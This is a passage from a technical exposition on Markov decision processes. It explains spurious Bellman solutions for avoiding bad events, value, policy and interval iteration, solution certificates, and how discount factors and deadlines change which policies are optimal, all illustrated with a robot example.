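The general equation does not determine the value of $\bot$. Every action there gives reward 0 and leads back to $\bot$, so the equation only requires that $V(\bot) = V(\bot)$, which any number satisfies. The same is true of home. If a programmer set $V(\text{home}) = -1$ by mistake, the values of the yard and the junction would also be −1. The equation would still hold in every state, but the robot would appear certain to break. From here on, home and $\bot$ both have the value 0, which leaves the robot's equation with exactly one solution, −0.04 in the yard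 and −0.0784 at the junction.

Now give the robot a second action in the yard, "wait", which leaves it where it is and carries no risk. The yard's equation was $V(\text{yard}) = -0.04$. It becomes

$$V(\text{yard}) = \max\{V(\text{yard}),\, -0.04\},$$

and every number from −0.04 upwards satisfies it. Positive numbers cannot be values here, because no reward is positive, but that still leaves every number from −0.04 to 0. Each of them gives a different value at the junction, where the equation is

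$$V(\text{junction}) = \max\{-0.10,\; -0.04 + 0.96\, V(\text{yard})\}.$$

The solutions at the junction therefore range from −0.0784 to −0.04.

The true value of the yard is 0, since a robot that waits there forever never breaks. The true value of the junction is −0.04, since the robot has a 0.04 probability of breaking on the way to the yard. These are the largest of the possible solutions. In general, the optimal value is the largest solution that is nowhere above 0.

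To see why, let $W$ be any solution without positive values, and let $f$ be a policy that always takes an action attaining the maximum in the equation for $W$. Applying the equation $n$ times gives

$$W(s) = \mathbb{E}^{f}_{s}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}^{f}_{s}[W(s_n)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}^{f}_{s}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

As $n$ grows, the right-hand side tends to $V^{f}(s)$, so $W(s) \le V^{f}(s) \le V^{*}(s)$. The optimal value is also a solution, so it is the largest one. The argument still works if $W(s)$ is at most the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so any such $W$ is a lower bound on the optimal value, which is useful for checking answers.

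### Starting from 0 and starting from −1

Value iteration begins with a guess for every state and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation again and again. The usual guess is $V_0(s) = -1$ in bad states and 0 everywhere else. Each iteration then computes, for every state that is neither bad nor an end to the run,

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s').$$

With this starting point, $V_n(s)$ is minus the minimum probability that the event happens within $n$ steps. Haddad and Monmege (2016) prove this by induction in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, using the fact that the best plan for $n+1$ steps takes one action and then follows the best plan for $n$ steps from the state it reaches.

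In a finite process, these numbers converge to the optimal value. They can only fall as $n$ grows, because more steps give the event more time to happen. They never fall below $V^{*}$, so their limit is at least $V^{*}$. The limit also solves the Bellman equation and is never positive, so it is at most $V^{*}$.

A cautious programmer might prefer to begin with −1, treating each state as disastrous until the calculation shows otherwise. For the robot with the "wait" action, the two starting points lead to different answers, even though home and $\bot$ stay at 0 in both:

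| Iteration | Yard, from 0 | Junction, from 0 | Yard, from −1 | Junction, from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.0784 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.0784 |

If the calculation starts from −1, driving raises the yard's value to −0.04 in the first iteration. Waiting cannot raise it further because it only copies the yard's current value. The calculation therefore stops at a solution of the equation that is not the correct value.

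Policy iteration can make the same mistake. It starts with a policy that fixes one action per state, computes that policy's value, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose the first policy takes the detour and then drives. Its value is −0.04 in the yard. Given that value, driving and waiting both have a value of −0.04. If the program keeps the current action in a tie, it keeps "drive" and stops.

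Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues recommend changing an action only when the new one is strictly better, because a program that switches at ties might alternate forever between equally good policies. But their listing of policy iteration for minimum probabilities takes only the process and the target set as inputs. With the strict rule, it would return 0.04 for the yard, where the correct minimum probability is 0.

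### Avoiding is not the mirror image of attaining

Once a program has found the true optimal value, it can use a greedy policy, which takes, in every state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. For avoidance, every such policy is optimal, by a proof that Ross credits to Strauch. In the yard, waiting has value 0 and driving has value −0.04, so the greedy policy waits.

A greedy policy for reaching home can fail in the way that Katoen's proof guards against. In the yard, driving and waiting both give a 0.96 probability of getting home if the best choices follow, so a greedy policy can always wait and never get there.

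Forejt and colleagues prevent this by recording a policy during value iteration and changing a state's action only when the probability strictly rises. In the yard, the probability of being home rises from 0 to 0.96 when the program evaluates driving. Waiting never raises it, so the recorded action remains "drive".

The advantage is reversed for policy iteration. Forejt and colleagues use it to maximise the probability of success in their task with a safe and a risky procedure, after adding a "wait" action at the start. The initial policy waits at the start, so it never succeeds from there. The second policy uses the risky procedure and succeeds with probability 0.5. The third uses the safe procedure and succeeds with probability 1.

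Keeping the current action in a tie is safe in such problems. The maximum probability of reaching a target is the smallest non-negative solution of its Bellman equation. When policy iteration stops, the current policy's probability also solves that equation, so it is at least the maximum. Since no policy can exceed the maximum, the current policy is optimal. For avoidance, the minimum probability is again the smallest non-negative solution, but a policy's probability of the event can lie above the minimum. Policy iteration can therefore stop at one of the larger solutions, as it did in the yard.

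| | Avoid breaking | Reach home |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy for the true optimal value | Always optimal | May wait forever |
| Policy iteration that keeps the current action in a tie | May stop at a wrong value | Stops at the right value |

### Finding the safe states first

The spurious solutions for avoidance all come from states in which the decision-maker can stay out of danger forever. A program can find these states before it does any arithmetic. Forejt and colleagues give a short graph search for this purpose:

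1. Start with the set $D = B$.
2. Add to $D$ every state in which each available action has a positive probability of leading into $D$.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

In every state outside $D$, some action is certain to keep the process outside $D$, so a decision-maker who starts there and always takes such an action never reaches the event. From any state in $D$, every policy has a positive probability of reaching it. The search uses only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities, so rounding errors cannot affect it.

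For the robot with the "wait" action, $D$ starts as {broken}. The junction joins $D$ because crossing and taking the detour can both break the robot. The yard does not join because waiting there cannot break the robot. The safe states are the yard, home and $\bot$. Without the "wait" action, the yard would also join $D$.

The repair is to fix the value of every safe state at 0 and solve the Bellman equation for the rest. The solution is then unique. Each action in a remaining state has some chance of moving the process to a state that joined $D$ earlier, so no policy can stay among the remaining states forever and pass the same value along without end. In the robot's case the yard is fixed at 0, and the junction gets $\max\{-0.10, -0.04\} = -0.04$ from any starting guess. Policy iteration also becomes correct, as the program no longer has to decide anything in the yard. (A discount factor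 below 1 leaves a unique solution too, but in general that solution is no longer the event's probability.)

Once the solution is unique, a linear program can find it exactly. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to linear inequalities. Here the task is to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s} V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \ \text{ for every } s \in D \setminus B \text{ and every } a,$$

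with $V(s) = -1$ in bad states and $V(s) = 0$ in safe ones. The inequalities keep each value at least as high as the promise of every action, and the minimisation pushes it down until it equals the best of those promises. For the robot with the "wait" action, the only unknown is the junction's value, which must be at least −0.10 and at least −0.04, so the answer is −0.04. The graph search is essential here as well. Without it, the inequality for waiting would be $V(\text{yard}) \ge V(\text{yard})$, which rules nothing out, and the minimisation would push the yard down to −0.04.

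Linear programming is too slow for the largest models. Forejt and colleagues left it out of their comparison of methods on eight verification problems, whose models had between 166,016 and 1.87 million states. Value iteration solved a network protocol problem with 1.46 million states in 59 iterations and a quarter of a second, but it took 70,681 iterations and 369 seconds on a consensus protocol with only 166,016 states. The number of iterations evidently depends less on the model's size than on how long the process can go on before its outcome becomes clear.

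Gauss–Seidel iteration, a variant of value iteration that uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round, was faster than ordinary value iteration on all eight problems. In the original robot example, it needs one round instead of two if it updates the yard before the junction. For the consensus protocol, it roughly halved both the iterations and the time. Policy iteration examined only six policies for that protocol, but evaluating them took 196 seconds, slightly longer than the 190 seconds for Gauss–Seidel iteration.

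### Infinitely many actions

Value iteration from 0 can fail if a state has infinitely many actions. In Maitra and Sudderth's countdown example, action $n$ at the starting state makes the bad event certain to occur after $n$ steps. The true value of that state is −1, but the computed value is still 0 after any finite number of iterations.

The limit of these computed values, 0, does not satisfy the Bellman equation. The computed value of each countdown state eventually reaches −1, so substituting the limits into the right-hand side of the equation gives −1 for every action at the start, and therefore −1 for the start itself. The error comes from choosing the best action separately for each number of steps $m$ and only then letting $m$ grow. With finitely many actions, the order of these two operations makes no difference, because some single action must be best for infinitely many values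 of $m$.

For good events, we can maximize over policies and take the limit in the number of steps $m$ in either order, even with infinitely many actions. The probability of reaching the event within $m$ steps never decreases as $m$ grows, so the limit is a supremum. Maximizing over policies also takes a supremum, and two suprema can always be swapped.

Infinitely many actions can also make memory or a clock necessary. Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* surveys models with countably many states and compares stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, with policies of all kinds. Stationary policies can come as close to the optimal value as any others when all rewards are zero or more, but they can fall far short when all rewards are zero or less.

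A guard who chooses a level of precaution each night shows how this happens. At level $k$, which can be any positive integer, a break-in occurs with probability $2^{-k}$. A guard who always chooses the same level will suffer a break-in sooner or later, however high the level is, and choosing at random from a fixed distribution does not help. But a guard who chooses level 11 on the first night, 12 on the second, 13 on the third and so on has a total risk of at most

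$$2^{-11} + 2^{-12} + 2^{-13} + \dots = 2^{-10} \approx 0.001.$$

Starting at a higher level reduces the risk further, so the optimal value is 0, but every stationary policy has value −1. According to Feinberg, stationary policies fall short of the optimal value only because of states of this kind, where the optimal value is 0 but no action attains the maximum.

### When successive values barely change

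A program has to stop after finitely many iterations. Most programs stop when no state's value has changed by more than some small threshold in the last iteration. This seems reasonable, but a small change does not imply a small error. If the error shrinks by a factor $\rho$ in each iteration, then after a change of size $\delta$ the remaining error is

$$\delta\rho + \delta\rho^2 + \delta\rho^3 + \dots = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\delta.$$

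For $\rho = 0.5$ the remaining error equals the last change. For $\rho = 0.999$ it is 999 times as large.

In a mild case from their tutorial, Forejt and colleagues make the safe procedure fail permanently with probability 0.1 and compute the maximum probability of eventual success with a threshold of 0.001. Value iteration stops after 23 iterations with a value of 0.74849 for the initial state. The exact answer is 0.75, so the error of 0.00151 is larger than the threshold.

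Haddad and Monmege designed a chain for which the error is much worse. It works like a board game on a row of squares numbered 0 to 20. A token starts on square 10, in the middle, and the first coin toss moves it one square left or right. After that, heads moves it one square further in the same direction, and tails returns it to the middle. The game stops when the token reaches either end. The board is symmetric, so the token reaches square 0 with probability 0.5.

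The bad event here is reaching square 0. The token needs at least ten moves to get there, and the probability that it does so in ten is $1/2^{10} \approx 0.00098$. By the tenth iteration, value iteration has counted only this one path. The largest change in any state has halved with each iteration and is now also 0.00098, which is below a threshold of 0.001. PRISM, a widely used model checker (a program that computes such probabilities for verification), stopped at this point and reported a probability of 0.000977. With a threshold on the relative change, it ran for 780 iterations and reported 0.198. Both times, it reported that the calculation had converged.

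Value iteration from 0 counts only the ways the bad event can happen within a given number of steps, so stopping early can make the process look safer than it is, but never more dangerous.

*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) tested three model checkers on Haddad and Monmege's example, and all three failed. On a model with 41 states, for which the correct answer was 0.5, MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943.

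An artificial chain could be a rare exception, so Baier and colleagues also examined PRISM's standard benchmarks. They used a threshold of $10^{-6}$ on 294 combinations of a model and a property. The result was off by more than $10^{-6}$ in 67 combinations and by more than $10^{-4}$ in 17, but never by more than $10^{-2}$. On ordinary models, then, the usual rule tends to lose only a few digits of accuracy. But Baier and colleagues also found one serious error in practice. For a simplified model of an error handler, value iteration gave a probability of 0.328597, while a sound method gave 0.687089.

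### Bounds from both sides

The sound method is interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege developed. It first searches the graph for the safe states and fixes their values at 0. It then runs value iteration twice in parallel, once from 0 and once from −1. The values from the first run fall towards $V^{*}$ and those from the second rise towards it, so the true value always lies between them. When the gap between the two is smaller than the threshold, the error is too.

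For the original robot, without the "wait" action, the interval closes after two iterations:

| Iteration | Yard | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.0784 |

Both ends of the interval are negated probabilities. After $n$ iterations, the run from 0 gives the minimum probability that the event has happened within $n$ steps, and the run from −1 gives the minimum probability that the process has not reached a safe state within $n$ steps. From the junction, the robot's lowest chance of not being home after one step is 0.10, which it achieves by crossing. The width of the interval therefore reflects the cases where the process has reached neither the event nor a safe state.

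If a programmer leaves out the graph search, the two calculations may never reach the same value. With the "wait" action, the yard's interval stays at −0.04 to 0, so the program never finishes. It doesn't report a wrong answer, though, because the true value of 0 is still inside the interval.

On the board with 21 squares, Haddad and Monmege needed 10,548 iterations to bring the width of the interval below 0.001, ending with an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. This is about a thousand times as many as PRISM ran before reporting 0.000977. Any kind of value iteration would need most of the extra iterations on this chain, because the token usually returns to the middle many times before it reaches an end.

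Haddad and Monmege also prove a limit on the number of iterations. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability. Suppose that from every undecided state, under every policy, the process has some chance of reaching either the event or safety within $I$ steps. That chance is at least $\eta^{I}$, so the probability of remaining undecided for $nI$ steps is at most $(1-\eta^{I})^{n}$. To reach a width of $\varepsilon$, the method needs at most

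$$I \left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(1-\eta^{I})} \right\rceil$$

iterations. For the original robot, $I = 1$ and $\eta = 0.04$, so a width of $10^{-6}$ takes at most 339 iterations. The method actually needs two. The formula proves that interval iteration always finishes, but says little about how long a particular problem will take.

Interval iteration can give exact answers if all the transition probabilities are fractions. The minimum probability is then also a fraction, and the size of the model limits its denominator. Once the interval is short enough, it contains only one fraction within that limit. Haddad and Monmege show that with $N$ states and a largest denominator of $d$, this takes at most $8N^3 \lceil (1/\eta)^N \log_2 d \rceil$ iterations. For the robot, with home and $\bot$ merged into one safe state, this bound is about 930 million, although two lines of arithmetic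 by hand give the exact value at the junction, −49/625.

### Certificates for the answer

Interval iteration guarantees a correct answer only if the program that runs it is correct. A model checker can have bugs, use faulty outside software, or lose accuracy through rounding. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the program also produce a certificate, a short list of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result.

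Suppose a program claims that the minimum event probability in each state $s$ is at most $x(s)$, with $x(s) = 1$ in bad states. The checker only has to confirm that, in every other state,

$$x(s) \ge \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s').$$

If this holds, the claim is true. The proof is the earlier argument about the largest solution, with the signs reversed. Since $-x$ is never positive and never exceeds the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, it is a lower bound on the optimal value. The check does not depend on how the program found the numbers, and it requires only one pass over the states.

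Claims that the probability is at least $x(s)$ are harder to certify. Reversing the inequality is not enough, because the spurious solutions pass that test. In the yard with the "wait" action, $x(\text{yard}) = 0.04$ satisfies the reversed inequality, although the robot can avoid breaking altogether. The certificate therefore needs a second number $r(s)$ for each state, called a rank, which proves that the event is not completely avoidable. The rank may be infinite. It is 0 in bad states, and in every other state it must satisfy

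$$r(s) \ge 1 + \max_a \, \min_{s' :\, P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} r(s').$$

From a state with finite rank, the process has some chance of moving to a lower-ranked state at the next step whatever the decision-maker does, and so has some chance of eventually reaching the event. Outside the bad states, the checker accepts a positive lower bound $x(s)$ only if $r(s)$ is finite.

Without the "wait" action, the yard and the junction can both have rank 1, since every action there can break the robot immediately. The checker then accepts the lower bounds of 0.04 and 0.0784. With the "wait" action, the yard's rank would have to satisfy $r(\text{yard}) \ge 1 + r(\text{yard})$. No finite number satisfies this inequality, so the checker rejects the false bound of 0.04.

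Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the method with a process of three states, $z$, $s$ and $t$, where $t$ is the event. In $s$ there are two actions. One leads to $t$ for certain, and the other leads to $z$, $s$ or $t$ with probability 1/3 each. The certificate consists of these numbers:

| State | Probability $x$ | Rank $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | ∞ |
| $s$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $t$ | 1 | 0 |

For the probability in $s$, the checker computes

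$$\min\Bigl\{\tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1,\; 1\Bigr\} = \tfrac12.$$

Since both sides are equal, 1/2 passes as both an upper and a lower bound. The rank of $s$ also passes, because both actions can lead directly to $t$, which has rank 0. The minimum probability in $s$ is therefore exactly 1/2. If the certificate gave 0.8 for $s$ instead, the calculation would yield 0.6. The checker would accept 0.8 as an upper bound, which is correct but less precise, and reject it as a lower bound.

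The checker could also contain a mistake, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved the theory behind the certificates in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. They then generated the checker, which calculates with exact fractions, from the verified definitions. The proof does not cover the software that reads the files or builds the process from the user's description, so mistakes there could lead to a correct certificate for the wrong process.

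Ordinary interval iteration had more trouble producing valid certificates than the theory suggests. Many of its certificates were invalid because computers usually round each result to the nearest number they can store, and a tiny error in the wrong direction can violate an inequality that would hold in exact arithmetic. Chatterjee and colleagues used two remedies. One is to round every result away from the true value, so that the interval becomes slightly too wide instead of too narrow. The other is to mix each new value with a fraction of the old one, which slows the calculation but makes its steady progress less vulnerable to rounding. Interval iteration worked best with both remedies and a weight of 0.05 on the old value.

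Chatterjee and colleagues added the method to the model checker Storm and tested it on 447 problems, with a time limit of 15 minutes per run. Between them, interval iteration with both remedies and an exact form of policy iteration solved and certified 396 problems, and each solved many that the other could not. Producing a certificate typically made interval iteration take 1.5 to 4 times as long, and at most doubled the time for policy iteration. The verified checker finished within a few seconds for processes with up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds for those with up to a million. Above 10 million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. Rejected certificates also exposed programming errors in the team's additions to Storm.

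## Discount factors and deadlines

All the calculations so far gave early and late breakdowns the same weight. Many programs instead use a discount factor below 1 or stop counting at a fixed deadline. Either choice changes the probability that the value measures and can change which policy is best.

### A race against a random clock

With the event reward, a path on which the event first happens at step $T$ has a single non-zero reward, at step $T$, so its discounted return is $-\gamma^{T}$. If the event never happens, the return is 0, which fits the same formula with $\gamma^{\infty} = 0$. The discounted value of a policy is therefore

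$$V^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s) = -\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\bigl[\gamma^{T}\bigr] = -\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{n} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T = n).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of crossing for the robot at the junction is −0.09, and the value of the detour is −(0.9 × 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.0384) ≈ −0.067. The detour is still better, but 0.067 is no longer the probability that the robot breaks on it, which is 0.0784.

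The number 0.067 is the probability of something else. Imagine a clock that can ring at any step from step 0 onwards. At each step it rings with probability $1-\gamma$, unless it has rung already, and it runs independently of the process. Let $K$ be the step at which it rings. Then $\Pr(K = n) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{n}$, a geometric distribution, and the clock stays silent through steps $0, \dots, n-1$ with probability $\gamma^{n}$. Hence

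$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\bigl[\gamma^{T}\bigr] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T = n)\,\Pr(K \ge n) = \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T \le K,\ T < \infty).$$

The negative of the discounted value is the probability that the event happens before the clock rings or at the same step. Chatterjee and colleagues interpret a discounted reward for a good event the same way in their work on reaching a target before extinction. On average, the clock rings at step $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is step 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and step 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

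A discount factor sometimes represents a real chance that the process will end. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats discounting as a rough model of a process that may end at any step with probability $1-\gamma$. In its example, a process with hourly steps has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, so $\gamma$ must be about 0.999998. A factor of 0.99 would give the same process an average life of about four days. If the process really can end this way, a breakdown that would have come after the end never happens, and the discounted value gives the right probability. If the programmer chose $\gamma$ only to make the calculation converge, the later breakdown still happens but hardly affects the value.

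The discount makes the calculation easier because the discounted Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. If two bounded solutions differ by at most $d$, applying the equation once shows that they differ by at most $\gamma d$, applying it again gives $\gamma^{2} d$, and so on, so they must be equal. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this as a reason for learning with $\gamma < 1$, since without a discount the learner may settle on a wrong solution.

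### Preferring a certain disaster

Suppose one action causes the event at step 1 with probability 0.10 and otherwise leads to permanent safety. Another action makes the event certain, but only at step 31. Without a discount their values are −0.10 and −1. With a discount they are $-0.10\,\gamma$ and $-\gamma^{31}$, so the certain disaster has the higher value whenever

$$\gamma^{30} < 0.10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma < 0.10^{1/30} \approx 0.926.$$

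At $\gamma = 0.9$, the 10 per cent risk at the first step has a value of −0.09, while the certain disaster at step 31 has a value of about −0.038, so the certain disaster is preferred. Discounting is equivalent to a random deadline that arrives with probability 0.1 at each step. The deadline will probably arrive before step 31, so the disaster seldom counts. Raising the discount factor delays this reversal but does not remove it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain disaster is preferred to the immediate 10 per cent risk if it comes at step 231 or later.

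A designer can keep the discount and avoid the reversal by giving the penalty at a fixed time. Suppose every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, a flag records whether the event has happened, and the −1 comes at step $H$. Every penalty then carries the same factor $\gamma^{H}$, so the best policy is the same as without a discount. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse end-of-episode rewards that depend on whether an agent has met its goal. If episodes can end early, penalties carry different factors and timing matters again, with a distortion of at most $1-\gamma^{H}$. Keeping this below 0.01 over 100 steps requires a discount factor of about 0.9999.

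In other tasks, the designer wants to delay the bad event. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright. One version gives a reward of −1 at each failure and 0 at all other times, with a discount. If the pole stays up for $K$ steps, the first failure contributes about $-\gamma^{K}$ to the return, so longer balancing is better. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this contribution is −0.37 for a fall after 100 steps and −0.00004 for a fall after 1,000 steps. Without the discount, it would be −1 in both cases.

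When the terminal event is good, the same discount favours reaching it sooner. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a backup policy that must bring a robot into a small, certified safe region within a limited time. The robot's motion is deterministic, so a safe arrival at step $T$ is worth $\gamma^{T}$ and the best policy takes the fastest safe route. Without discounting, every safe route that eventually arrives would be worth 1.

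### When the event is certain in the long run

The pole illustrates a weakness of the undiscounted value. If the event happens with probability $p > 0$ at every step from step 1 onwards, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is $(1-p)^{n}$, which tends to 0. A risk of 0.001 per step and a risk of 0.01 per step therefore both have the value −1, although the first allows ten times as many steps before the event on average. The discounted value separates them:

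$$V_{\gamma} = -\frac{p\,\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about −0.09 for the smaller risk and −0.50 for the larger.

Random disturbances will make a walking robot fall sooner or later. *First Passage Value* (2014) notes that calling such systems "unstable" is misleading, since falls can be very rare. The paper starts from the average number of steps until failure. If the risk of falling at each step is a constant $p$, this average is $1/p$, so a risk of 0.001 gives 1,000 steps and a risk of 0.01 gives 100. The paper then extends the method to cover variability as well as the average.

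Maximising the discounted value doesn't always maximise the average time to failure, because bringing a failure forward lowers the value more than delaying it by the same number of steps raises it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain failure at step 50 has the value −0.605. An even chance of failing at step 1 or step 129 has the lower value −0.632, although its average time to failure is 65 steps.

Risks much smaller than 0.001 can also make the event certain. If each step of waiting in the yard breaks the robot with probability 0.0001 instead of 0, waiting forever breaks it with probability 1. Without a discount, the best action is then to drive, and the yard's value drops from 0 to −0.04. Any positive risk per step, however small, causes the same drop.

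In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) identify this sensitivity as an obstacle to learning policies for goals stated in temporal logic. No finite number of trials can distinguish zero risk from a sufficiently small positive risk, so without further assumptions a learner cannot guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of trials. Discounting removes the jump at zero risk. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting forever has a value of −0.0098 when the risk is 0.0001, and this value approaches 0 smoothly as the risk shrinks.

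But driving has the value −0.0396 at that discount factor, so the robot now waits. It will certainly break, after 10,000 steps on average, although driving would have got it home with probability 0.96.

### A fixed deadline

A deadline of $N$ steps replaces the random stopping time with a fixed one. The value is then minus the probability that the event occurs by step $N$. Over 100 steps, a constant risk of 0.001 per step gives a value of −0.095, and a risk of 0.01 gives −0.63.

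Running value iteration from 0 for exactly $N$ rounds computes the optimal value. Each round depends only on the previous one, so the solution is unique.

With a deadline, the best action can depend on the time. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) therefore defines a policy as a sequence of rules, one for each step. In the yard with $m$ steps left, driving breaks the robot with probability 0.04 and waiting until the deadline breaks it with probability $1 - 0.9999^{m}$, so waiting is better for $m \le 408$ and driving for $m \ge 409$. Discounting avoids this complication because, as long as the geometric clock has not rung, the remaining time has the same distribution as at the start.

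A deadline can also reverse preferences, and more abruptly than a discount factor. With a deadline of 30 steps, a policy that is certain to cause disaster at step 31 has value 0, so it ranks above any policy with an immediate risk of disaster. But the designer knows where the cut-off is and can set it to the length of the mission.

The table compares the three choices for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 100$, with a risk of 0.0001 per step while waiting in the yard.

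| | No discount | Discount | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the value is the probability of the event | at any time | before a random clock rings | by step $N$ |
| Solutions of the Bellman equation | sometimes many | one | one |
| Best action depends on the time | no | no | sometimes |
| Value under a constant risk of 0.001 | −1 | −0.09 | −0.095 |
| Value under a constant risk of 0.01 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.63 |
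| Best action in the yard | drive | wait | wait |

### How close to 1 is close enough

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\gamma^{T}$ approaches 1 on every path where the event happens and stays 0 on every other path, so the discounted value approaches minus the event probability. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves this for a fixed policy and for the best policy at each discount factor.

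*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a method for choosing a discount factor $\gamma$ that keeps the relative error within $\varepsilon$. The first step is to find an $n$ such that the probability of reaching the bad event within $n$ steps is at least $1-\varepsilon/2$ times the probability of ever reaching it. The second is to choose $\gamma$ so that $\gamma^{n} \ge 1-\varepsilon/2$. For a constant risk of 0.001 per step and an error of 1 per cent, $n$ is about 5,300 and $\gamma$ about 0.999999. This factor is higher than necessary, since the formula for constant risk shows that 0.99999 is enough.

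Discounted values can identify the best policy even when they are inaccurate as probabilities. A finite process has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the lowest event probability and the next lowest. If discounting changes every probability by less than this gap, no worse policy can have a better value than the best one. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* uses a similar argument to show that, above some discount factor, the optimal policy also maximises the probability of meeting its goal.

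In 1962, David Blackwell proved the more general result that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the known result that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. This is because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the values of two policies are equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. In the second case, the ranking of the two policies doesn't change above the largest discount factor at which their values are equal.

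*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This threshold is 0.926 in the choice between a 10 per cent risk and disaster at step 31. It is 0.9976 in the yard, so a discount factor of 0.99 was too low there.

Getting the same answer at a few discount factors does not reveal the threshold. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action pays 1 immediately. A second pays 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value $6\gamma - 8\gamma^{2}$ is above 1 only when $\gamma$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. A third has a value of 1 at $\gamma = 0.75$ and less at every other discount factor. The first action is best at 0.2 and 0.6, but a program that used 0.4 would choose the second, and one that used exactly 0.75 might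 return the third.

General bounds on the threshold use only the size of the model and its numbers. Grand-Clément and Petrik apply a theorem about the smallest possible distance between two roots of a polynomial. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, compare only policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. For $n$ states, whole-number rewards of size at most $W$ and transition probabilities with common denominator $M$, they show that a discount factor is high enough if

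$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} < \frac{1}{4\,W M^{n-1} \binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}}.$$

For the robot with risky waiting, $W = 1$, $M = 10{,}000$, and $n = 4$ when home and $\bot$ are merged. The 2023 bound requires a discount factor within about $10^{-280}$ of 1, and the 2026 bound requires one within $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$. The true threshold is 0.0024 below 1.

The factor $M^{n-1}$ is unavoidable in general. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a process in which the decision-maker can repeatedly accept a reward of −1 for a $1/M^{n-1}$ chance of a permanent reward of 1 per step. Accepting is worthwhile only if the discount factor is extremely close to 1. Because the permanent reward never stops, the example does not show that the event reward, which comes only once, can require a discount factor equally close to 1.

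Blackwell optimality also asks for more than the lowest event probability. For $\gamma$ close to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{T}\bigr] \approx \Pr(T < \infty) - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[T\,\mathbf{1}\{T<\infty\}\bigr],$$

so among policies with the same event probability, a Blackwell-optimal policy puts the event off for longest on average. It chooses the constant risk of 0.001 over 0.01, although both have the undiscounted value −1. To minimise the event probability alone, a weaker criterion suffices, for which Allamigeon and colleagues prove a separate bound. If every policy eventually reaches the same end state, the binomial coefficient in this bound falls from about $2 \times 10^{29}$ to 166,650 for a process with 100 states, but the factor $M^{n-1}$ remains.

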